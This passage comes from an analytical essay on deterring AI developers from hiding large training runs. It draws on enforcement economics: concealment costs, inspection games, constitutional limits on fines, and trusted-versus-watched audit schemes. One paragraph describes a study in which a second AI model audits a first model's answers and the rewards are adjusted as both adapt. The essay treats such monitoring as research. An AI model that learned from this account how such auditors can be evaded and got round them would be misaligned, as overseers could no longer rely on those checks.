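Larger fines also give offenders more reason to hide violations. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) models offenders who can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught, and finds that the best fine is then not necessarily the highest possible one. Hiding a violation takes up engineers' and lawyers' time that could have gone to something useful, whereas a fine only transfers money.

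How far this undermines deterrence depends on how much concealment costs. Suppose the invented developer can halve its p each time it spends $10 million. If it could not hide the run, a $900 million fine would deter it, because the expected fine would be $45 million. With one round of concealment, it spends $10 million and expects to pay $22.5 million in fines, which leaves it $7.5 million better off than if it had complied.

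Even so, a large enough fine deters violations. At $1.6 billion, two rounds of concealment cost $20 million and leave an expected fine of $20 million, while three rounds cost $30 million and leave $10 million. Either way, the developer loses the whole $40 million gain, and any other number of rounds would cost it more, so any fine above $1.6 billion is enough. Concealment therefore doubles the fine that the regulator needs. If the fine is fixed at $20 billion, the regulator has to audit about two developers in a hundred instead of one. Concealment only slightly weakens the argument for the maximal fine when the fine deters everybody, because a firm that obeys spends nothing on hiding, but it weakens the argument more when some firms offend anyway.

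The example also shows that G/p, the smallest fine that removes the gain, is too low to deter a firm that can hide. *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* makes the related point that once concealment costs count, setting the expected penalty equal to the violator's gain is not the best policy, even if the gain is always smaller than the harm.

The evidence that firms respond to enforcement by hiding what they do is mostly informal. Heyes (1994) refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere had made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to inspect. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) work out how a higher fine can lead a price-fixing cartel to overcharge its customers more. The cartel responds to the fine by spending more on secrecy, which lowers its chance of detection and can make a larger overcharge worthwhile.

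According to *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, the maximum fine is best when inspectors arrive unannounced, but a lower one may be better when they give notice. A regulator that wants to rely on very high fines therefore has good reason not to announce its audits in advance.

### Courts that hesitate

A judge who would readily impose a $10 million fine may want much better evidence before imposing one that closes the company. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) shows that if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so maximal penalties for every offence may encourage crime. Andreoni concludes, without relying on fairness to the offender, that the penalty should fit the crime.

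A fine can become too large to deter. Suppose the regulator overseeing the invented developer proves half of its cases when the fine is trivial, and that this share falls by 12.5 percentage points for every $1 billion added to the fine. The other steps in detection stay the same.

| Fine | Share of cases the regulator proves | Detection probability | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million | 40% | 4% | $32 million |
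| $2 billion | 25% | 2.5% | $50 million |
| $3 billion | 12.5% | 1.25% | $37.5 million |
| $4 billion | 0% | 0% | $0 |

Only a fine between about $1.1 billion and $2.9 billion outweighs the $40 million gain. The $20 billion fine, which let the regulator dismiss nearly all of its auditors, would now deter nobody. Feess and Wohlschlegel (2009), in *Why higher punishment may reduce deterrence*, also find that deterrence rises and then falls as the penalty increases, in a model where courts fear punishing the innocent. The penalty that deters most tends to be higher in better legal systems, they find. In the example, if stronger evidence halved the rate at which judges became less willing to impose the fine as it grew, the most effective fine would be $4 billion instead of $2 billion, and the expected fine would reach $100 million.

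Judges have reason to hesitate, because mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence. If courts acquit a share A of the guilty firms that come before them and convict a share C of the innocent ones, Polinsky and Shavell show that a firm violates the rule when

G > (1 − A − C) × p × fine,

where p is here only the chance of coming before the court. A firm that may have to pay even if it obeys has less to gain by obeying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, look at lenders and other institutions that check what applicants tell them. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties.

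Reluctance to punish should be weaker for a duty to notify than in criminal trials. It is easy to check whether the regulator received a notice, and the court doesn't have to determine the developer's state of mind. Whether the run crossed the threshold is harder to establish. A court could well be reluctant to impose a $20 billion fine on a developer whose count came to 1.02 × 10^25 operations by one method and 0.98 × 10^25 by another.

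### When higher fines justify more audits

If courts won't impose the maximal fine, the regulator may be wrong to make up the difference with more audits, as Garoupa explains in *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment*. In his example, a crime does harm of 100 and the maximal fine is 2,000, so the multiplier principle calls for a detection probability of 5 per cent. If courts will impose no more than 500, the same principle calls for 20 per cent. But detection costs money, and he finds that the best probability could be less than 10 per cent, which would deter offenders much less than a fine of 2,000 at 5 per cent.

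Garoupa's reasoning goes back to his earlier paper, *Optimal magnitude and probability of fines*. Becker treats fines and detection as substitutes, so more of one allows less of the other. Garoupa shows that they become complements when the expected fine is far below the harm. If offenders had no money, every fine would be zero and catching them would deter nobody, so the state should spend nothing on detection. Once offenders have some money to lose, catching them becomes worthwhile.

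A small example shows both effects. Suppose forty developers would gain $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $40 million by hiding a run. Each percentage point of p costs the regulator $5 million, and preventing a hidden run is worth $2 million to society. If the law limits fines to $100 million, each percentage point adds $1 million to the expected fine and deters one more developer. That benefit is worth only $2 million, so the regulator should audit nobody. If the limit is $400 million, each point deters four more developers, worth $8 million, and the regulator should raise p to 10 per cent, at which point everybody obeys. If the limit is $800 million, a p of 5 per cent is enough to deter everybody. The best p therefore rises and then falls as the limit increases. A government with very low fines should expect to hire more inspectors after raising them, and should look for savings only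 when most firms already comply.

### An inspector who responds to offenders

Every argument so far rests on the assumption that the regulator sets an audit rate and keeps to it. Tsebelis (1989) argues in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* that this is a mistake. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat rain as a probability, because the rain doesn't depend on the decision. Drivers can't treat speed limit enforcement the same way, because police officers prefer to enforce the limit when people are breaking it and to do something else when nobody is. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating such an opponent like the weather.

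He models this as an inspection game in which two players each do the best they can given what the other is doing. Suppose an audit costs the regulator $1 million, and penalising a hidden run is worth $50 million to it in harm averted and public credit. The fine itself goes to the treasury, not the regulator. An audit of a guilty developer succeeds one time in five, so it is worth $10 million on average. The developer gains $40 million by hiding its run, and the fine is $800 million.

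No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the regulator always audits, the developer files its notice. But then the audits find nothing, so the regulator stops paying for them, the developer starts hiding runs, and the regulator goes back to auditing. The only equilibrium is one in which both players are unpredictable, each acting just often enough to leave the other indifferent. The regulator is indifferent about auditing when

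share of runs hidden × $10 million = $1 million,

so the developer hides 10 per cent of its runs. The developer is indifferent about hiding when

audit rate × 0.2 × fine = $40 million,

which gives an audit rate of 25 per cent with a fine of $800 million. The fine doesn't appear in the equation that sets the share of runs hidden. Raising it changes only the number of audits:

| Fine | Audit rate | Share of runs hidden |
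|---|---|---|
| $800 million | 25% | 10% |
| $1.6 billion | 12.5% | 10% |
| $4 billion | 5% | 10% |
| $20 billion | 1% | 10% |

This is the "paradox of penalties". The regulator with a $20 billion fine again audits one developer in a hundred, as Becker's argument recommends, but 10 per cent of all runs stay hidden however high the fine is. To reduce that share, the government has to change the regulator's incentives. The share would fall to 5 per cent if an audit cost $500,000, or if a successful case were worth $100 million to the regulator. Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to regulated industries generally, and claims that in equilibrium larger fines don't change firms' behaviour.

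The result holds only if the fine is large enough to deter a developer who is certain to be audited, which here means more than $200 million. Below that amount the developer hides every run, so raising the fine from $150 million to $250 million would cut the share of hidden runs from 100 to 10 per cent. The result also requires that the value of a successful case to the regulator not depend on the fine. If that value rose in proportion to the fine, because large fines bring publicity and advance careers, doubling the fine would halve the share of hidden runs. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter*, rebuilt the payoffs in Tsebelis's game from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

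The paradox also depends on the players reaching the equilibrium. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the same game, training one AI model to solve problems and a second to audit its answers. In equilibrium, the penalty for a bad answer again affects only the audit rate. But they find that the equilibrium is generally unstable, so the models may not settle there. They report up to 52 per cent fewer hallucinations on programming problems when they kept adjusting the rewards as the models adapted. Legislators can't revise penalties nearly as often, so the paradox may be best read as meaning that an early drop in violations after a fine goes up need not last.

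The most important assumption is that the regulator can't commit to an audit rate. Tsebelis considers a version in which the police choose their rate first, and observes that any rate above the equilibrium one would stop all violations. He then argues that the police would want to lower the rate, and violations would return. This argument fails if something prevents the regulator from lowering the rate. Suppose a statute requires it to audit 26 per cent of developers every year, whatever it finds. With the $800 million fine, a developer would expect to pay $41.6 million if it hid its run, so it files. The audits cost $260,000 per developer, which is $10,000 more than in the equilibrium where a tenth of runs stay hidden.

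If the regulator commits to an audit rate, it can again use a higher fine to make up for fewer audits, as Becker proposed. With a fine of $1.6 billion, a committed audit rate of 13 per cent deters just as well. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume commitment in their model for this reason. The institution publishes its audit policy before applicants act, so applicants know the expected penalty. The paper gives published audit criteria and checks required by statute as realistic examples.

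Such a promise is awkward to keep, because a successful regulator spends money every year on audits that find nothing. Its superiors may also be unable to tell whether it is keeping the promise, since a low number of cases could mean that everyone obeys or that nobody is looking. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, which covers doping in sport among other subjects, analyses this problem for misconduct that nobody outside can observe. If several levels of monitoring would produce the same visible result, the monitor can get away with the lowest. A higher expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum amount of monitoring that superiors can obtain. Hidden training runs fit this description well, so it would be wise to make the regulator account for the audits it carries out as well as the violations it finds.

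### A few very rich firms

The argument for very high fines and few audits is strongest when a state polices millions of people and each inspection costs a lot compared with the harm at stake. Frontier AI is nearly the opposite. If twenty developers were subject to the duty and an audit cost $1 million, auditing all of them every year would cost $20 million. Auditing each with a 1% probability would cost $200,000 a year on average. The $19.8 million saved is less than half of what the hypothetical developer gains from a single hidden run. By giving up that saving, the regulator could reduce the necessary fine from $20 billion to a little over $200 million, which courts are much more likely to impose.

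Very low audit rates are also hard to believe in when there are few developers. With twenty developers, auditing one in a hundred a year means one audit every five years on average. A developer might see no audits for four years and reasonably conclude that the programme had ended. Auditing every firm annually avoids this. It also resolves the inspection game, because the regulator has no audit rate left to adjust and everyone can see whether the audits took place.

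Some objections don't apply to firms this wealthy. Risk aversion is a poor reason to spare a company with $20 billion of revenue and many shareholders, and such a company can pay $800 million if the law lets the regulator collect from the parent and not just the subsidiary that ran the chips. But wealth makes concealment and judicial reluctance worse. A rich developer can afford discreet engineers and years of litigation, and a judge will hesitate to impose a fine that could close one of a handful of leading laboratories. Above some level, a larger fine may lead developers to spend more on lawyers and secrecy without improving compliance. Marginal deterrence matters only if the fine is too small to deter every violation, which is likely when the law limits it to a fraction of what the developer could pay.

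## What happens when the law caps penalties near the harm or the gain?

The hypothetical developer could afford the fine of just over $800 million that would deter it, but the law may not allow a regulator to impose it. Legislatures set maximum fines, and courts strike down penalties they consider out of proportion to the harm or the wrong. If the cap is below the fine needed for deterrence, the regulator has to raise the probability of detection until the largest lawful fine is enough.

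### The break-even detection probability

Let C be the penalty cap, meaning the most that a violator can lose, including any profit it has to surrender. A firm that gains G by violating the rule expects to lose at most p × C, so the penalty deters it only if

p > G/C.

The break-even detection probability is G/C, the gain divided by the cap. If the invented developer gains $40 million, this probability is 8 per cent under a $500 million cap and 40 per cent under a $100 million cap.

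Some laws cap the penalty at a multiple of the gain. If the cap is k times the gain G, the penalty can deter only if the probability of being caught, p, exceeds 1/k, however large the gain is. A penalty capped at the gain itself therefore can't deter. When p is below 1, the firm gains (1 − p)G on average from violating. Even if the regulator caught every violator, the firm would be indifferent between violating and complying.

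A cap of k times the harm can deter a violation only if p exceeds G/(kH), so its effect depends on how large the gain is relative to the harm. A firm that saves $1 million by doing $10 million of harm will obey if it would have to pay compensation equal to the harm more than one time in ten. But if the firm saves $10 million by doing $1 million of harm, it won't obey even if it has to pay nine times the harm every time.

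The table below assumes that the harm equals the gain, which makes the two kinds of cap the same. Punitive damages are sums that a court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensation, to punish and deter. Treble damages are three times the loss, and Craswell gives US antitrust law as an example.

| Cap, as a multiple of the gain | Break-even detection probability | A rule with this effect if harm equals gain |
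|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Compensation alone, or surrender of the profit |
| 2 | 50% | Compensation plus an equal sum in punitive damages |
| 3 | 33% | Treble damages |
| 5 | 20% | Compensation plus four times as much in punitive damages |
| 10 | 10% | Compensation plus nine times as much |
| 20 | 5% | Compensation plus nineteen times as much |

These figures assume that the court measures the gain correctly. Suppose it recognises only half of the developer's $40 million gain, because there are no invoices for the safety work the developer skipped. A cap of 20 times the recognised gain is then $400 million, and the break-even probability doubles to 10 per cent.

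### Compensation and disgorgement

Ordinary damages are limited to the harm because their purpose is to compensate the victim. Deterrence is a by-product, though damages still deter well when nearly every victim sues or when the harm is many times the gain.

Disgorgement stops at the gain for a similar reason. In US federal law it comes from equity, a body of remedies that English judges developed for cases where damages were inadequate. Courts could use equity to take away a wrongdoer's profit, but not to punish him. The American Bar Association's *Liu v. SEC* explains that the Supreme Court applied this limit in 2020 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC may recover no more than the wrongdoer's net profits, after deducting legitimate business expenses, and the award has to be for victims. Net profit is G, so the decision fixes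 k at one. The Cato Institute's *Liu v. SEC* objects that SEC disgorgement has often left defendants worse off, which makes it a penalty in practice. The amount taken beyond the gain is what made disgorgement useful for deterrence.

The main recent change is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The justices unanimously held that the SEC can take a wrongdoer's profit without proving that investors lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). Federal appeals courts had disagreed about this since 2020. The scope and constitutional status of the remedy remain unsettled (Campbell, Nowak and colleagues, *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement, But Leaves Questions*).

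*Sripetch* should help a regulator whose cases have no obvious loser, though perhaps not one that enforces a duty to report. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Court dismissed the worry that disgorgement would now reach purely technical violations because Sripetch had not denied invading his victims' legally protected interests. It is hard to say whose protected interest a developer invades by failing to file a notice. The ruling affects how often the SEC can recover a profit, but doesn't let it recover more than the profit.

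Disgorgement does have a procedural advantage over civil penalties. Morgan Lewis' *A Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers* (2026) describes a June 2024 decision that gave defendants a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities violations. Equitable remedies have traditionally carried no such right, although Lowenstein Sandler's *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without Proving Investor Loss* notes that Justice Thomas questioned in *Sripetch* whether disgorgement should now carry it. For now, the SEC can avoid a jury most easily by seeking disgorgement, which can't deter violations on its own.

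### Ratios of punishment to harm

Punitive damages allow a court to go beyond the harm. Under the multiplier principle, the total should be H/p. Compensation already covers H, so the punitive part is H/p − H, and its ratio to compensation is

(1 − p)/p.

Polinsky and Shavell's 1998 article *Punitive Damages* centers on this formula. They argued that courts should normally add punitive damages only when the wrongdoer had a chance of escaping liability, and that a corporation's wealth is a poor reason for adding more. The formula gives a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 1 when injurers pay half the time, 9 when they pay one time in ten and 19 when they pay one time in twenty.

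The leading American case on the ratio of punitive damages to harm, *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), concerned a failure to disclose. BMW's American distributor sold repaired cars as new, without disclosing the repair, if it had cost no more than 3 per cent of the car's price. Ira Gore, of Alabama, drove his for nine months before a car detailer noticed the new paint. A jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages, or about $4,000 for each of the 983 repainted cars sold nationwide. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award, and the U.S. Supreme Court then struck down the remaining $2 million as "grossly excessive".

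The Court's central concern was fair notice, because due process entitles a company to know both what conduct the state may punish and how severely. Judges deciding whether an award is excessive are to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and how it compares with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. BMW had caused only economic harm, the ratio of award to harm was 500 to 1, and Alabama's maximum civil penalty for a deceptive trade practice was $2,000. But the Court declined to set a maximum ratio, and accepted that a higher ratio may be justified when "the injury is hard to detect".

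The jury had in effect applied the multiplier principle with a p of about one in a thousand. Part of the trouble was that it counted sales Alabama had no right to punish, since about 60 per cent of the repainted cars went to buyers in states where BMW's silence was not an unfair trade practice. According to a footnote in the opinion, the same method would give $56,000 if confined to the 14 cars that BMW sold in Alabama. That is also H/p if one buyer in 14 recovers his loss. Alabama's civil penalty of $2,000, by contrast, would not have deterred BMW. If the company gained what its buyers lost, the penalty was half of its gain on each car, so hiding the repairs would have been profitable even if the state had caught every sale.

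The U.S. Supreme Court tightened the limit on ratios in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell, a driver it insured, for the policy limit of $50,000. It assured him that he wasn't liable, took the case to trial and lost, leaving him with a judgment of $185,849. Utah's courts eventually awarded the Campbells $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. To justify the punitive damages, Utah's highest court cited testimony that State Farm's conduct was so secretive that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000.

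Taken literally, that estimate would have implied a penalty of $50 billion for $1 million of harm. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the premises behind the Utah award had nothing to do with whether it was reasonable or proportionate to the harm. It said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that where compensation is already substantial, the limit may be an amount equal to it. It was also concerned that punitive damages serve the purposes of criminal penalties without the protections of a criminal trial. Polinsky and others filed a brief asking the Court to reverse the award, while Keith Hylton, who has written on the economic theory of penalties, asked it to affirm.

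In a 2007 case against the cigarette maker Philip Morris, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. Whether that is compatible with multiplying penalties to make up for low detection depends on whose violations the extra money covers. If one firm commits twenty violations and the regulator catches one, a penalty of twenty times the harm covers the firm's own record. If twenty firms commit one violation each and the regulator catches one firm, that firm also pays for the other nineteen. The incentives are the same in both cases, but the second penalty is much harder to defend as fair. An economist can reply that all twenty firms took the same risk and each faced an expected penalty equal to the harm it did, but a judge still has to justify the full penalty to the one firm that was caught.

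The Court went lower still in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), a case over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Applying federal maritime law rather than the Constitution, it cut punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages. The justices wanted penalties to be more predictable. They acknowledged that courts had allowed higher ratios for wrongs that are hard to detect, but nobody could have overlooked this spill. With p so close to one, the economic formula would have called for a ratio near zero, so the Court allowed more punishment than the formula would have.

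### The motel that hid its bedbugs

Six months after *State Farm*, Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc*, upheld punitive damages of 37.2 times the compensatory damages. Posner was a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, and his opinion partly applies it. In 1998 an exterminator found bedbugs in several rooms of a Chicago motel and offered to spray every room for $500. The motel refused. By the summer of 2000 it was instructing its desk clerks to call the bugs ticks. That November it rented a brother and sister a room marked in its own records as not for rent until treated. It filled 190 of its 191 rooms that night. The bugs bit both guests, and a jury awarded each of them $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages.

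The motel claimed that the Constitution allowed no more than $20,000 each in punitive damages, four times the compensation. Posner answered that the Supreme Court had not limited the ratio to four to one, or even to single digits. He agreed that punishment should fit the wrong, but thought that this principle gives way somewhat when detection is very unlikely, as with littering, or when the offence is lucrative. The motel had kept renting out rooms by concealing the infestation. He wrote that if wrongdoers are caught only half the time, they should pay twice as much when they are caught. The harm was also small and hard to value. Only $50,000 would have been at stake under the motel's proposed limit, and the guests might have struggled to find a lawyer willing to fight a rich and stubborn defendant for that amount.

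The motel charged more than $100 a night, so it took in about $19,000 on a night when every room was full. Under the ceiling it proposed, it would have owed these two guests less than three such nights' revenue. The actual awards came to $382,000, or about twenty nights' revenue.

Low detection helped to justify the ratio but did not determine it. Posner never estimated p. His remark about wrongdoers who escape half the time, if treated as a formula, would produce a ratio of 37.2 only if about one victim in 38 recovered anything. He suspected that the jury had set each guest's award at $1,000 for every room in the motel, and he thought a judge should police a range of acceptable sums rather than find the right one. He also warned that most of his reasons weaken when the injury is huge, as in a billion-dollar oil spill. A large AI developer that hides a run conceals its conduct as the motel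 did, but the sums involved are closer to those in the oil spill.

### Limits on fines owed to the state

The punitive-damages cases concern money that juries award to private plaintiffs. When a regulator fines a developer, the Excessive Fines Clause of the US Constitution's Eighth Amendment limits the amount. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Customs inspectors found Hosep Bajakajian and his family about to board an international flight with $357,144 in cash. He had not reported it, although federal law requires travellers to report sums above $10,000. The government sought to confiscate all of it, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that this would be grossly disproportional to the offence. The Congressional Research Service describes the crime as "solely a reporting offense". Taking the money abroad was legal, and the government would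 have lost only the information that it had left the country.

Training a large model is legal too, and a developer that hides a run deprives the government of information. The developer's lawyers would surely rely on *Bajakajian*. The regulator would have a decent answer, since the Court gave weight to the fact that Bajakajian was not a money launderer, drug trafficker or tax evader, the people Congress had in mind when it passed the reporting law. By contrast, a frontier developer is the kind of firm a compute threshold is meant for, and it hides the run to escape other safety duties.

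*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) extended the Excessive Fines Clause to the states, so it also limits what New York or California can collect. Indiana had tried to confiscate Timbs's $42,000 Land Rover after a drug offence that carried a maximum fine of $10,000.

European Union law has a general principle of proportionality, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties that are disproportionate to the offence. EU legislation also commonly requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The requirement to be dissuasive favours higher fines where detection is rare, but the EU's Court of Justice has been cautious about large fines for breaches of reporting duties. In *Chmielewski* (2015), it rejected a Hungarian fine of 60 per cent of the cash that a traveller had failed to declare at the EU's border. The court found this disproportionate because the fine punished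 only the failure to declare, not any fraud behind it. The decision is close to *Bajakajian*, although the two courts work from different texts.

A statutory maximum gives the clearest notice of the penalty, because anyone can look up the worst case, and it lets elected legislators decide how far an agency may go. But it takes no account of what the violator gained. When a motel in Chicago was renting out infested rooms, Illinois capped the fine for reckless conduct at $2,500, about an eighth of the motel's takings for one night. Low maximums also restrain punitive damages, because courts compare the damages with the fine. Judge Posner justified a larger award against the motel by noting that other guests had also been at risk and that Chicago could have revoked its licence.

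### Counting violations

Statutory maximums usually apply to each violation, so the effective cap depends on how the law counts. If M is the maximum for one violation and n is the number of violations, the break-even probability is

G/(n × M).

Suppose the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If an unreported run counts as one violation, the developer's $40 million gain is 40 times the maximum fine, so the run would be profitable even if detection were certain. If each day the run goes unreported counts as a separate violation, the maximum reaches $365 million after a year, and the break-even detection probability is about 11 per cent. After 800 days, the maximum is $800 million and the break-even probability falls to 5 per cent.

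Counting by the day suits a duty to report, because the developer remains in breach until it files. It also makes the penalty grow while the run stays hidden, which helps offset the delay before discovery. But quick discovery lowers the maximum fine. If the regulator discovers the run after thirty days, it can fine the developer only $30 million, which is less than the gain.

Other laws count by person, by item sold or by false statement. The total can depend heavily on what is counted. In *Gore*, a loss of $4,000 per car comes to $56,000 if the court counts only the cars sold in Alabama, and about $3.9 million if it counts those sold nationwide. A rule that counts by person can produce enormous fines when a company leaks customer records, but it does little to penalize an undeclared training run, which may have no users and no identifiable victims.

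Counting each violation separately raises the statutory cap, but courts can still find the total disproportionate. In *Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that penalties of a few thousand dollars gave fair notice that even 14 violations might cost a company millions. In *Maksimovic* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice rejected an Austrian scheme of fines for missing employment paperwork, partly because the fines multiplied with the number of workers and had no overall ceiling.

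### Recovering the gain before punishing

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates many of its penalties by estimating the economic benefit of the violation and adding a "gravity component" for the seriousness of the offence. The benefit includes costs that the firm avoided altogether, such as running a treatment plant, and the return it earned by postponing other costs. The agency's computer model, BEN, adds interest to these amounts up to the date the penalty is paid, so the violator gains nothing from a slow case. The EPA starts with the benefit mainly so that polluters do not end up better off than competitors who obeyed the law.

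If the penalty consists of the benefit, G, plus a gravity component, S, the break-even probability is G/(G + S). A gravity component equal to the benefit lowers this probability to 50 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent requires a gravity component 19 times the benefit. For the hypothetical developer, that is $760 million, the same as the fine on top of forfeiture. Statutory maximums may prevent a penalty that large. The Clean Water Act, for example, allows up to $25,000 a day for each violation, before adjustment for inflation.

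The EPA's method works best when the agency finds most violations. Factories with permits to discharge into rivers have to measure their discharges and report the results, so the EPA learns of many violations from the violators. When the probability of detection, p, is near one, recovering the benefit and adding a modest punishment is enough to deter violations. The same penalty may not deter a factory that falsifies its measurements or an AI developer that never files a report, because regulators are less likely to detect those violations.

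### When a missing report does no measurable harm

A cap based on harm is particularly unsuitable for a duty to report. Suppose a court values the harm from a missing notice at $10,000, the cost of the staff time needed to reconstruct its contents. Compensation plus punitive damages of nine times the harm comes to $100,000, while the developer gains $40 million. Even the 500-to-1 ratio that the Court rejected in *Gore* would yield only about $5 million. Deterring the developer when p is 5 per cent would require a ratio of about 80,000 to 1.

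The regulator could ask the court to count the harm that might have followed. American law permits this for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award in an earlier case because the defendant's scheme would have done far more damage if it had succeeded. But that scheme had an identifiable target, whereas the loss from a hidden model is speculative. Even if the court accepted the earlier assumption of a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss, a total penalty of ten times the expected harm would be only $100 million, and the break-even probability would be 40 per cent. For the same ratio to deter the developer at a p of 5 per cent, the court would have to accept an expected harm of more than $80 million, or more than an 8 per cent chance of the $1 billion loss, and no regulator has the evidence to prove that.

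A legislature has more freedom than a jury. It can authorise a fine based on the gain or on the developer's revenue, without mentioning harm, and it can put on record that the fine is large because regulators will find few violations. A published maximum of $800 million would give a developer the notice that BMW lacked, and American judges are supposed to defer substantially to legislators on the size of sanctions. A court could still find the fine disproportionate. In *Bajakajian*, Congress had prescribed forfeiture of the entire sum, and five justices refused to allow it.

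## Which firms should a regulator with few inspectors audit?

Annual audits of every frontier developer would cost little compared with what is at stake, but a legislature may not pay for them. Suppose a regulator oversees twenty firms and has enough staff for two audits a year. Each firm would gain $40 million a year by violating the rule, and the penalty cap, C, is $100 million. Assume for now that an audit of a guilty firm always ends in the full penalty.

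If the regulator picks two firms at random, each firm has a 10 per cent chance of an audit. A violator expects to lose $10 million and gain $40 million, so all twenty violate. The break-even audit rate is 40 per cent, so the regulator would need more than eight audits a year to make every firm comply. But two audits can still deter some firms if the regulator concentrates them. If it picks two firms each year from the same group of four, those four each face a 50 per cent chance of an audit and comply, while the other sixteen violate with no risk of an audit.

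The choice of firms is less obvious when some gain more from a violation than others. Under the same cap, an audit rate of 20 per cent deters a firm that gains $20 million, but a firm that gains $80 million requires a rate of 80 per cent. A regulator that wanted as many compliant firms as possible would audit those with small gains. Garvie and Keeler (1994), who model pollution agencies with limited powers and budgets, find that firms with higher compliance costs usually receive the larger share of enforcement.

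### Trusted firms and watched firms

A regulator can also choose which firms to audit by their compliance record. Winston Harrington proposed this to explain why most American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules even though penalties were rare and tiny. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) reports Harrington's figures for Connecticut, which in an average year issued notices for about 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221.

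*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington 1988) divides firms into two groups, a trusted group that the regulator rarely audits and a watched group that it audits often. A trusted firm caught in a violation joins the watched group, and a watched firm can return to the trusted group once an audit shows that it is complying. Harrington built on two papers about income tax. Landsberger and Meilijson (1982) let the tax authority vary a person's audit rate based on the violations it had already found, and Greenberg (1984) sorted taxpayers into three groups.

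Suppose fifteen of the twenty firms are trusted and five are watched, and the regulator audits one firm from each group every year. The audit rates are p₁ = 1/15 for trusted firms and p₂ = 1/5 for watched firms. A watched firm pays C for a violation, but a trusted firm only loses its trusted status. Every watched firm that passes an audit becomes trusted again.

Let L be the extra cost, to a firm that always violates, of being watched instead of trusted. This year the difference is the expected fine, p₂C. It persists next year unless the regulator has caught the trusted firm in the meantime, in which case both would be watched. If a dollar next year is worth β dollars today,

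L = p₂C + β(1 − p₁)L, so L = p₂C / (1 − β(1 − p₁)).

A watched firm that complies for a year gives up G. In return it avoids the expected fine, and with probability p₂ an audit clears it and saves it βL. It therefore complies if

G < p₂C + βp₂L.

With β at 0.9, L is $125 million. The right-hand side is $20 million for the avoided fine plus $22.5 million for the chance of release, or $42.5 million. The five watched firms therefore comply, although the fine alone would offset only half of what they gain by violating. All fifteen trusted firms violate, so each year one audit catches a trusted firm and the other clears a watched one, and the sizes of the two groups stay constant.

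The scheme works partly because it treats trusted firms leniently. If they too had to pay $100 million when caught, trusted status would be worth less. The largest gain the scheme could deter among watched firms would then fall from $42.5 million to $35 million, and those firms would stop complying.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, sets out this algebra in general form and finds a design that needs fewer audits. A watched firm cares about how long it can expect to stay trusted after its release, but not about why that period ends. The regulator can therefore stop auditing trusted firms and instead move one of the fifteen, chosen by lottery, to the watched group each year. This saves an audit without changing the incentives. If the regulator uses both audits on watched firms, it can watch eight of them and draw two replacements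 a year, so each watched firm faces an audit rate of 25 per cent.

| Use of two audits a year | Largest gain deterred | Firms complying if each would gain $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all twenty | $10 million | 0 |
| Fixed list of four | $50 million, on the list | 4 |
| Harrington's groups, five watched | $42.5 million, if watched | 5 |
| Friesen's lottery, eight watched | $47.5 million, if watched | 8 |

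Harrington's version does only slightly better here than a fixed list, while the lottery doubles the number of compliant firms. The lottery would be hard to defend in public, though, because the regulator would spend its whole budget auditing firms it expects to be complying and would audit none of the twelve violators.

### Where records help less

None of these schemes makes the trusted firms comply. Friesen proves that grouping has no advantage if the goal is full compliance. A firm that always obeys pays the same in either group, so it has no reason to fear the watched group. Only the expected fine for trusted firms can make them comply, and that again takes more than eight audits a year. Grouping therefore suits pollution rules better than a duty to report, because a regulator may settle for less pollution, but one hidden run may be the dangerous one. The exception is when being watched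 hurts even a firm that obeys, because it disrupts work or frightens customers. Every firm then has some reason to avoid the watched group.

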